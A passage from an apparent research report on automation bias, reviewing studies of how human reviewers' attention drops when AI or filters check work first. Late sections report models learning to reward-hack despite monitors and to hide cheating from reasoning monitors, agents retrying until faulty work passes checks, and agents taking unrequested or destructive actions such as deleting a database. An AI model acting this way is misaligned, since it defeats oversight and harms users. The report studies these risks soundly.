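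Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways the missing marks might have misled readers. Readers may have searched an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly. Or they may have seen something doubtful and taken the absence of a mark as a sign that it was harmless, although the makers intended the software only to point out places to look.

The original trial had given the readers some reason to be reassured when the software marked nothing. In each set of 60 cases in that trial, it had left only one or two cancers unmarked, along with six to eleven healthy cases. In the new set, it left 27 cases unmarked, and nine of them were cancers. Nobody told the readers that the software would do so much worse, and many seem not to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial. The readers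 had little chance to discover that their earlier trust was now a mistake, because nobody told them which cases were cancers.

### The same test with modern AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of comparing different people by testing the same readers twice. Ten readers from the British screening programme examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader recalled 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% when working with the AI.

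An eye tracker recorded how often readers' eyes settled on a point in the image. For cancers that the AI had missed, this fell from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second, about 6%. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain why readers no longer recalled nearly half of the cancers they had recalled before. As with the circuit boards, people kept looking in much the same way but acted less often on what was in front of them. The change in how they judged the images may well matter more than any reduction in searching, though the average could hide a few short but important glances.

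The AI's mistakes didn't always mislead the readers. When the AI had wrongly marked healthy cases as suspicious, readers correctly decided not to recall 39% of the women, compared with 21% when they worked without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the AI marked three spots but scored them only 10 to 35 out of 100 for suspicion. The number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

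So readers recalled fewer women both when the AI missed a cancer and when it raised a false alarm. The AI could have made them more cautious about recalling anyone, but so could seeing the cases a second time. Everyone worked without AI first, so the study doesn't show which did.

The harm in practice also depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test, because the researchers had chosen the cases to include many failures. A 32-point drop on those 14 lowers the share of all cancers recalled by about 11 points, before counting any help the AI gives with the others. If the AI missed only one cancer in ten, the same drop would lower that share by about 3 points, and a modest improvement on the remaining cancers could offset this.

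*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) also tracked readers' eyes, but used a more balanced set of cases, 75 with cancer and 75 healthy. With AI, the 12 radiologists looked closely at 9.5% of the breast's area, compared with 11.1% without it. But they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the places where there was a cancer. They also became better at telling cancers from healthy cases. Their average score rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

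These radiologists had moved their attention from places where it was seldom useful to places where it was useful more often. A researcher who measured only the area they covered might have called them careless. The same habit is dangerous when the AI points away from the cancer. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers warned that relying too much on a mistaken AI could lead to missed cancers.

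### Looking for bombs and missing knives

At some airports, software puts a red frame around anything in an X-ray image that might be an explosive. It doesn't look for guns or knives, which screeners must find themselves. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested how the software affects screeners' search for those weapons. They analysed the results of 99 professional screeners, who each judged 534 bags, with up to 15 seconds per bag. About a quarter of the bags contained a bomb, a gun or a knife.

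For all three groups of screeners, the software correctly framed 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 false alarms. In the first group, all the false alarms were on harmless bags. In the second, they were all on bags that held a gun or knife, but the frame was around something else. The third group had half of each. The share of knives found was about 8 percentage points lower in the second and third groups than in the first. Screeners in those two groups may have examined the framed object, decided it was harmless and ended their search too soon.

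The screeners often rejected the false alarms correctly, so this is a different problem from trusting a filter too much. A warning can do harm even when the person judges it correctly, if dealing with it uses up the effort a full search needs. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, note that bright marks on a mammogram also capture attention, which may make people rely on them more.

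In every group, screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs. The software had framed 75%, so screeners must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed, even if they accepted every correct frame. Huegli and colleagues regard the screeners' ability to tell correct alarms from false ones as evidence against complacency. They also argue that nobody could become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms were correct.

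That argument is convincing for bags with a red frame. But complacency behind a filter mostly concerns items that raise no alarm, and a screener sceptical of every frame might still look too briefly at a bag without one. No group worked without the software, so the experiment can't show whether screeners would have found even more of the missed bombs on their own.

### Where people and machines do better together

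Germany has tested AI in ordinary breast screening on a much larger scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women whose mammograms were each read by two radiologists. Radiologists could choose to use an AI that labelled some cases "normal" before they read them. If they then judged a case harmless that the AI had rated highly suspicious, they saw an alert asking them to reconsider.

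Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, after adjusting for who read the images and how suspicious the AI rated them. They also recalled slightly fewer women when using AI. The radiologists decided case by case whether to use it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, though the result held under several other ways of adjusting for their choices.

Even in this successful programme, radiologists seem to have looked less carefully at cases the AI labelled normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on those cases and 30 on cases without a label. Some difference is expected because clearly healthy images take less time to read. The study also couldn't time radiologists who worked without AI. The number of cancers found is stronger evidence. Among cases the AI labelled normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women when at least one of the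 two radiologists was using the AI, and 25 in 107,164 when neither was.

That is about 13 per 100,000 women with AI and 23 without. The numbers are small and unadjusted, and radiologists may have used the AI for easier cases. If the whole difference came from reduced attention, the AI's reassurance would have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. Its alerts led radiologists to reconsider cases in which doctors then confirmed 204 cancers. The second radiologist would have caught some of these anyway, but the alerts could easily have made up for the missed cancers.

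MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, also supports using AI in screening. It compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading in 105,915 women (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The rate of interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, was 12% lower with AI. This rate is a useful measure of the whole system because it includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

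These results are consistent with the experiments in which readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had missed. Alberdi and Taib filled their tests with the machine's failures to study them, while the German and Swedish studies counted its failures and successes as often as they occurred in practice. People can do worse when the machine is wrong and still do better overall, if it is right often enough and catches things they would have missed.

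How much a machine adds depends partly on how good the people already are. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners and found that explosives detection software helped only a little where they already did well alone, but a lot where they did worse and the software was accurate. Similarly, a mammography study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* found that AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. By the same reasoning, experts have more to lose than beginners from relying on a machine.

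The order of work probably matters too. The readers in Taib's study saw the AI's marks while deciding, and a missing mark could reassure them. In Germany, the alert appeared only after the radiologist had reached a verdict, so it could help the radiologist catch a missed cancer but could not lead them to overlook one they had already found. The "normal" label appeared before the verdict, and detection seems to have fallen in the cases that carried it. No study here compared the two orders directly, and the studies also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

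Some aids flag so many possible problems that they make people more suspicious instead of less. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists used an older system that put an average of 2.8 marks on each case. They identified cancer in 42% of readings of cancer cases, up from 32% without the system. But they also raised more false alarms, recalling healthy women in 24% of readings, up from 17%. All 19 recalled more women when they used the system.

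Airports can automatically send every bag that triggers an explosives alarm for a second search, instead of letting the screener overrule the alarm. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler et al., 2018) compared these two approaches with screening without explosives detection software. The automatic second search gave the best detection, with slightly more false alarms. It prevents screeners from wrongly dismissing a correct alarm, but they must still look for whatever the software didn't flag.

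If the machine is good enough, people may add very little by checking what it has passed. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that, in Germany, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI if nobody had read the cases the AI called normal. It was 17.6% higher when radiologists read every case. Reading those 154,891 normal-labelled cases once, at the average of 39 seconds each, takes about 1,700 hours, or more than 80 hours for each of the 20 cancers found among them.

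## Do people check AI outputs less closely when automated checks pass?

AI agents often deliver code with automated test results, and a programmer may see that the tests passed before reading any of the code. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dinithi Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes passed the tests even though it was wrong.

Each participant completed six short Python tasks, and the agent wrote one function for each. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had an obvious error that made the automated checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent fault, which the checks did not catch. Participants needed a passing result before they could submit the code, but the instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own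 examples and question the agent.

In one task, the function had to calculate a member's balance by subtracting refunds from charges. The agent's code ignored refunds, and the checks still passed. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the fault at once, because the balance would have been the full charge instead of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%, excluding one with no usable result. The share varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund fault, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended.

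### Looking in the wrong place

The researchers traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
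| Fixed the fault | 28 |

In more than 90% of cases, participants did some checking of their own. The most common failure was using checks that were unlikely to expose the fault, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its own code. Most programmers would have looked diligent if judged by the number of tests they ran.

Participants rarely knew that they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.1 for the faults they missed and 4.3 for those they fixed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more. The sixteen people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants seem to have had some sense of when they had checked less, but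 it hardly affected their confidence in the code.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair itself, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of reading would have been enough. Participants' eye movements did not reliably differ between successful and failed tasks. Similarly, people in the circuit-board experiment uncovered defects without noticing them.

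Skill probably mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely delegated.

### What failures taught the participants

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of silent faults participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did some checking of their own about 92% of the time both before and after this feedback, but their later checks were better aimed. One participant who had failed a task suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. This fits the idea that people look harder once they expect to find something. However, everyone received the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

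A visible failure in the previous task may also have helped. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It also doesn't quite fit the explanation that alertness wears off, which would predict a return to the rate before the visible failure. Participants had fixed roughly 40% of the silent faults that came before it in the same set of three tasks, but the rate afterward fell to 9%. With so few people, chance is a likely reason for much of the drop.

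The experiment can't show how the automated checks affected people's attention, because every group had them. One participant said of the tests and checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Without the checks, the same person might have tested the code more, or run one example and assumed the same thing. The researchers also chose the silent faults because the checks would miss them, so the 61% failure rate doesn't measure how often faulty code gets through in ordinary work.

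### Approving what an agent does

Users of AI agents also have to approve or reject commands before they run. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests, and in August it put the figure at 97%. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to them.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that people check less closely. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97%. Anthropic's paid testers usually approved planted commands that were plainly dangerous, which is much better evidence.

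The same data show that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Plans arrive less often than permission requests and describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Users may also reject a harmless plan because they want something else, so the rates for plans and permission requests don't measure the same kind of care. But they do suggest that people engage more with decisions about the direction of the work than with repeated requests to run commands.

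Many users have stopped most permission requests from appearing. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Anthropic published these figures to justify making its automated filter the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

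It also compared harm under manual approval and under the filter, using real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the filter, an AI model judged that the agent had done serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is useful because it measures harm, not just attention. But users chose which mode to work in, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions among those with the filter, their percentage would be lower even if the filter prevented no harm.

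### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Some programmers may approve an AI agent's commands without close review because they plan to read the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review code and approve actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, so how carefully someone reviews code is a poor guide to how they treat permission requests.

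The 61% figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes developers who were lax about only one type of action. Developers were most cautious about letting the agent read passwords and other sensitive files, where a mistake could be more serious. Of the developers, 21% often approved such access without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

Other results are harder to explain as developers dividing their effort sensibly. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and grow more relaxed. Developers of safety-critical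 systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits and can't show what caused those habits. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because respondents finished implausibly fast.

### Attention withdrawn or attention moved?

If people approve more actions but watch the agent's progress more closely, they may have shifted their attention rather than reduced it. Anthropic's usage data offer some support for this. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of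 turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

The increase in interruptions may have other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions may differ from newcomers who soon give up, and they may set harder tasks, which give an agent more chances to go wrong. Someone who approves each action can also stop the agent by refusing a request, but someone who has switched off the requests has to interrupt it, so some of the added interruptions may be replacing refusals.

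Users often respond to what an agent produces. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, shows that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent was writing. They asked for corrections more often, after about 46% of prompts, and this share was about the same even when the agent wrote all the code. But users can correct only the problems they notice, so they wouldn't complain about a function that silently ignores refunds until someone tried a refund.

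Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more independence compensated by taking other precautions. Those developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were not significantly more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access.

Even if people shift their attention from the agent's commands to the finished code, they may notice problems too late. A programmer who reads the code can undo a bad edit, but the code won't show that the agent read a password file or deleted a database along the way. Someone or something has to check such commands before they run, so the shift makes sense only if a filter or sandbox handles them.

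A long record of approvals doesn't show what a user wants, either. Salerno and colleagues, who followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, found that how closely people examined an agent's work depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. An agent that learned from such approvals could gain permission for things its user never read.

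### When a model decides what to ask about

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing how a filter affects the person supervising the AI. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant tried to take 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

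The first group had to approve or refuse every action. In the second, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent participants the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Asked about everything | Asked about what the model passed on | Own rules |
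|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions that ran | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

People behind the model approved slightly more of the excessive actions than people who saw everything. Their approval rate was higher for six of the seven actions, but the overall gap was only six points, and Yan doesn't report a test of it. The comparisons Yan does report have margins of error of 11 or 12 points either way, so a gap of this size could easily be chance.

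It is still surprising that the second group did no better. Seven of its ten requests were for actions that went too far, compared with seven of 18 in the first group, so the low-prevalence effect should have made people in the second group more alert. They also averaged 12 seconds per request, compared with about 8 in the first group. The harder requests may take longer to read, but it looks as though people spent some of the time the model saved them on the remaining requests, without refusing more of them.

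One reason may be that the requests did not include the reason the model had passed them on. Another is that approving an excessive action isn't always a lapse. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, a call nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. Some of the gap with the first group arises because people who wrote "never" did not see requests they would probably have refused. But of all excessive actions, including those blocked or allowed automatically, 60.4% ran. That is 20 percentage points more than in the first group, so filtering by people's own rules can't explain the whole gap.

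People may have felt that the rules they had set already protected them, so whatever still came through was probably acceptable. Yan's experiment can't confirm this, because the three systems differed in several ways and Yan did not ask people why they approved. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result. All three groups felt about equally in control.

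### Marks, warnings and silence

A warning on some items may make people trust the others more. Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear and colleagues tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). People who saw warnings on some false headlines judged the false headlines without warnings to be slightly more accurate than did people who saw no warnings. In a second experiment, which asked what people would share, marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect. An unmarked headline then looked unchecked, rather than as if it had passed a check.

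A filter that flags some AI outputs could create the same impression about the rest. But a filter usually examines every output, so those it doesn't flag are somewhat safer, whereas the absence of a warning on a headline means little because fact-checkers never get to most headlines. Whether a reviewer trusts an unflagged output too much depends on how much risk remains.

Users may also be wrong about what has been checked, and by whom. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When the "Needs approval" setting was selected, Claude sometimes let an AI model approve an action without telling the user. In one case it created an email draft this way. A draft does little harm, but a user who trusts the setting's name will assume that Claude has done nothing unless they have seen a request for approval.

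Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written and changed how they reviewed it, but did not review it more thoroughly overall. They also cite research that found that projects accepted pull requests co-written by AI faster than those written only by people, with fewer comments and reviews. The AI co-written pull requests may have been simpler, so faster acceptance doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers were careless.

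Requiring people to approve an AI tool's work doesn't guarantee that they will be sceptical of AI output. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people spent about 15 minutes with an AI tool for reviewing research literature. The tool stopped at certain points until the user approved its work. Afterwards, 35% rated their trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study had no comparison group without the required approvals, so the participants may have felt the same way before they began.

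None of these studies of AI tools compares answers marked "verified" with the same answers unmarked. The headline experiments give reason to expect that such marks affect trust, but the effect may differ for code because programmers can run it, while many people have no means of checking a headline, which takes only seconds to judge.

### The missing experiment

To find out how believing in a filter affects a reviewer, a researcher has to change only that belief. None of the studies described so far does this. Yan's groups received different numbers and mixtures of requests. The circuit-board robot changed both what people believed and how many unmarked defects were left to find. Everyone in *Looks Fine to Me* had the automated checks.

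An experiment could test this without deceiving participants. The researcher would run a real filter on a large batch of AI-written code and keep only what passed, including some pieces with known faults. All participants would review the same code, but the researcher would tell only half of them that a filter had already examined it. Any difference between the two groups in the share of faults found would therefore come from knowing about the filter.

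The results would be more useful if the researcher also varied how common the faults were, for example one piece of code in five for some participants and one in 50 for others. A gap between the experiment's two main groups from the first piece of code would point to trust in the checks. If both groups checked less closely as they went on, and the decline was steeper where faults were scarce, that would point to the rarity of faults.

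The other addition is a third group that learns exactly which faults the filter checks for. The faults left in the code should include some of those kinds and some of other kinds. People who check less closely overall would miss more of both. People who shift their attention to faults the filter doesn't cover would find more of those and miss more of the ones it does.

This design would test only whether knowing about a filter makes people less careful. To find out whether the filter does harm overall, another group would have to review the unfiltered batch, including the bad code that the filter removed for the other groups.

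The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose people who hear nothing about a filter find 39% of the faults, the share that participants fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*. The researcher would need about 350 attempts in each group, or 175 programmers with two faults each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 29%. Detecting a fall to 19% would take about 40 programmers per group. Both figures are somewhat too low because they treat one person's two attempts as independent. But Anthropic's study of planted commands had 1,053 paid testers, so a company that sells coding agents could afford to run the larger version.

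## How does a reviewer differ from a shopper?

A shopper who overpays for milk loses their own money. When a reviewer passes a bad output, most of the loss usually falls on someone else, such as a customer, a patient or the owner of a database. A reviewer's attention is therefore more likely to drop too low.

### Who bears the loss

In the formula for the reviewer's threshold, *L* is what the reviewer personally loses by passing a bad output. Suppose each bad output that is passed does $100 of harm, but the reviewer bears only part of it, through a smaller bonus, a reprimand or guilt. The table keeps the other figures from the earlier example, with 10,000 outputs, 100 of them bad.

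| Reviewer's own loss per missed fault | Filter's catch rate at which reading stops | Bad outputs that get out, no filter | With a 50% filter | With an 80% filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 74% | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| $80 | 27% | 72 | 50 | 20 |
| $70 | Reads nothing even without a filter | 100 | 50 | 20 |

A much weaker filter is enough to make a reviewer stop reading if the reviewer bears $80 of the harm instead of $100. At $70, the reviewer wouldn't read even without a filter, so every fault the filter catches is a gain. Similarly, a price cap can't make shoppers compare less in a market where none of them were comparing.

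The steep drop between $100 and $70 comes from assuming a constant price per unit of information, and the students in Dean and Neligh's experiment responded to rewards much less sharply. If the reviewer instead pays 25 cents to read each output in full, lower personal stakes still reduce attention, but a reviewer without a filter stops reading only when the personal loss falls below $25.

### Effort beside a capable machine

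Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who has a worker and an AI looking for the best course of action. The AI finds it with probability *E*. The worker finds a good option with probability *e*, which takes effort to raise. The worker and the employer may prefer different options.

If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI finds nothing. The worker therefore chooses *e* so that

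(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*),

where *b* is what the worker gains from getting their own favourite option and *g*′(*e*) is the effort needed to raise *e* slightly. If the worker has the final say, the left side becomes (1 − *Eβ*)*b*, where *β* is the share of *b* that the worker gets from the employer's favourite option. Since *β* is at most one, people with the final say work at least as hard. But a better AI reduces effort in both cases, except that it makes no difference to a worker with the final say who gets nothing from the employer's favourite.

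If the AI succeeds 75% of the time and *β* is 0.8, then under the paper's simplest effort costs the worker finds an option 40% of the time when they have the final say and 25% of the time when the AI has it.

A mediocre AI can leave the employer worse off than having no AI. Suppose the worker's favourite option is worth 80% as much to the employer as the best one. Without an AI, the employer gets 80% of the maximum. With an AI that makes the final decision but succeeds only 37.5% of the time, the employer gets 69%. The AI must succeed 75% of the time for the employer to be as well off as without one. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps the worker trying. This conclusion depends on the worker's effort falling steeply as the AI improves. If effort falls only a little, a better AI always helps the employer.

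A reviewer who checks what a filter has passed is in a similar position to a shopper, because finding a fault matters only if the filter missed it. Athey says in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job.

### Recruiters and fact-checkers

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar theory on 181 professional recruiters. Each looked at 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that measured people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. One group worked alone. The other groups received recommendations from an AI that they were told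 was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time.

| Help from AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| AI that was right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 |
| AI that was right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 |

The one-point difference in accuracy between the last two groups could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI did better by a margin of borderline statistical significance. Dell'Acqua concludes that a very good AI can make people "fall asleep at the wheel". But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so it seems more likely that the weaker AI made people work harder than that the better one made them slack off.

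Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the instructions also described the 85% AI's performance as "very well" rather than "well", so the wording might explain the difference. He adds that the recruiters who used the 85% AI would have scored about ten points higher if they had copied its answers. They must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In that group, relying on the AI too little lowered accuracy more than relying on it too much.

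*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found something similar among amateur fact-checkers. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. For each one, they had a link to a Google search and an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that the statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI put the chance at 50%.

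In the second stage, new participants judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. When they saw the probability, they spent about seven seconds less on statements the AI rated more than 75% likely to be true, but only one second less on those it rated between 25% and 75%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this drop in effort barely reduced the quality of what people found out for themselves. Overall accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, because the AI's information improved accuracy more than the drop in effort reduced it.

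The participants' larger problem was overconfidence in their own judgement. They would have done better to copy the AI whenever it was fairly sure. When the researchers let the AI decide the statements it was fairly sure about and gave people only the rest, accuracy rose to 74.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access, was right 86.4% of the time alone. The researchers estimate that letting people decide the 14% of statements where they should do better than this model would raise accuracy only to 86.7%.

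The two experiments show that people can put in less effort when they work with a machine and still rely on it too little. Both paid people for accuracy and neither varied the amount, so they don't show how people behave when they gain nothing from being right, or when a mistake would hurt someone else.

### A known limit and an uncertain one

A price cap is a known limit on one visible number. If the cap on milk is 7.35 shekels and the milk is labelled 8, a shopper who knows the cap can see that the shop has broken the rule. A filter only makes certain faults less likely, and nothing marks the ones it misses.

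Doubt about a filter may not keep a reviewer alert. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example, who bears the full $100, thinks the filter is equally likely to catch 50% or 95% of bad outputs. The reviewer then expects 27 or 28 bad outputs to get past the filter, barely enough to make reading worthwhile, and so catches only about 4% of those that do. That estimate is reasonable, but if the filter turns out to be the weak one, about 48 bad outputs get out, nearly twice the 26 that would have if the reviewer had known.

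If the reviewer knows that the filter covers only some faults, attention should fall only for those faults. If the reviewer thinks the filter checks everything, attention will fall for all faults, and the harm will be greatest for those that only the reviewer would catch.

### How bad a miss can be

The cap also limits how much a shopper can lose by not looking, since shops can't legally charge more than 7.35 shekels for the milk. A filter doesn't limit the damage done by the outputs it misses. Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live production database.

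The prospect of a disaster should make reviewers more careful, but their own losses are limited, however large the harm. If a fault costs a company's customers $5 million and the reviewer who missed it loses a job worth $50,000, the reviewer's loss is 1% of the customers' loss.

Reviewers also learn little about rare disasters from experience. Suppose one bad output in 1,000 is catastrophic and the rest are minor. With the 80% filter, 20 bad outputs in every 10,000 reach the reviewer, so a catastrophic one gets through about once in 500,000 outputs. A reviewer could work for years and see only minor faults. Severe losses therefore make inattention more harmful, but they may not make reviewers more attentive.

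### Finding out about mistakes

A shopper gets some feedback from the receipt, which shows what the milk cost but not what other shops charged. A reviewer may get none. If a faulty contract goes out and nobody disputes it for three years, the reviewer has no reason to think the filter or their own reading failed.

Organisations don't learn much from one another's mistakes either. Reid and colleagues say that data on real failures of AI agents remain scarce, partly because companies worry about their reputations. Companies mostly don't report the subtler failures they find internally, so a reviewer who relies on news of dramatic public failures may expect the wrong kinds of fault.

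Feedback doesn't always correct people's beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every statement, and they were still badly overconfident. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Accurate feedback can also reduce attention, because a reviewer who learns that a filter almost never misses anything has less reason to read.

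### When the AI adapts to the filter

Unlike a seller, an AI system doesn't respond directly when people look less closely. But it can change in response to the filter if its developers use the filter's verdicts in training.

*Designing Monitor-Based Interventions* is one of several recent studies of this problem.

In that paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), researchers penalised models during training whenever a monitor detected cheating, meaning a shortcut that earned a high score without doing the task properly. The models consistently learned to cheat anyway, and to respond in ways that made the monitor less accurate. Simulated monitors whose mistakes were more frequent but unrelated worked better, probably because a model can't learn to exploit mistakes that follow no pattern.

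Such changes may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers started with a small model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor reading its written reasoning. Further training made the remaining cheating easier to detect, with few false alarms.

An AI agent can also get past a filter without any training, by trying again. GitHub's agent, for example, tries to fix whatever problems the automated checks find. Often this will produce a real repair. But if an agent can't do a task properly, and each faulty attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing the filter, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five attempts will pass.

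Adaptation makes a reviewer's inattention more harmful, though it doesn't itself make the reviewer less attentive, because the reviewer relies on an outdated catch rate. Suppose the 80% filter catches only 40% of the 100 bad outputs from a new version of the AI. A reviewer who still believes the old figure reads nothing, and 60 bad outputs get through. If the reviewer knew the new figure, they would start reading again and only 26 would get through.

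The AI becomes more like a seller if developers also train it on reviewers' approvals. Careless approvals would then reward faulty work, and the next version could produce more of it for everyone.

### Faults that both miss

The same faults may be hard for both a filter and a reviewer to catch. In the report's first example, the filter caught 80 of 100 bad outputs and the reviewer, alone, caught 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, two bad outputs get past both. But if the ten that the reviewer misses are all among the 20 that the filter misses, ten get out, as many as with no filter. The reviewer then catches only 50% of the bad outputs that the filter lets through, despite reading as carefully as before.

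The evidence on how much these blind spots overlap is mixed. In Alberdi and colleagues' mammography study, the cancers that the software left unmarked were also harder for readers working without it. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking study, participants' own assessments correlated only weakly with the AI's, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, perhaps partly because the participants could search the web and that version of GPT-4o could not.

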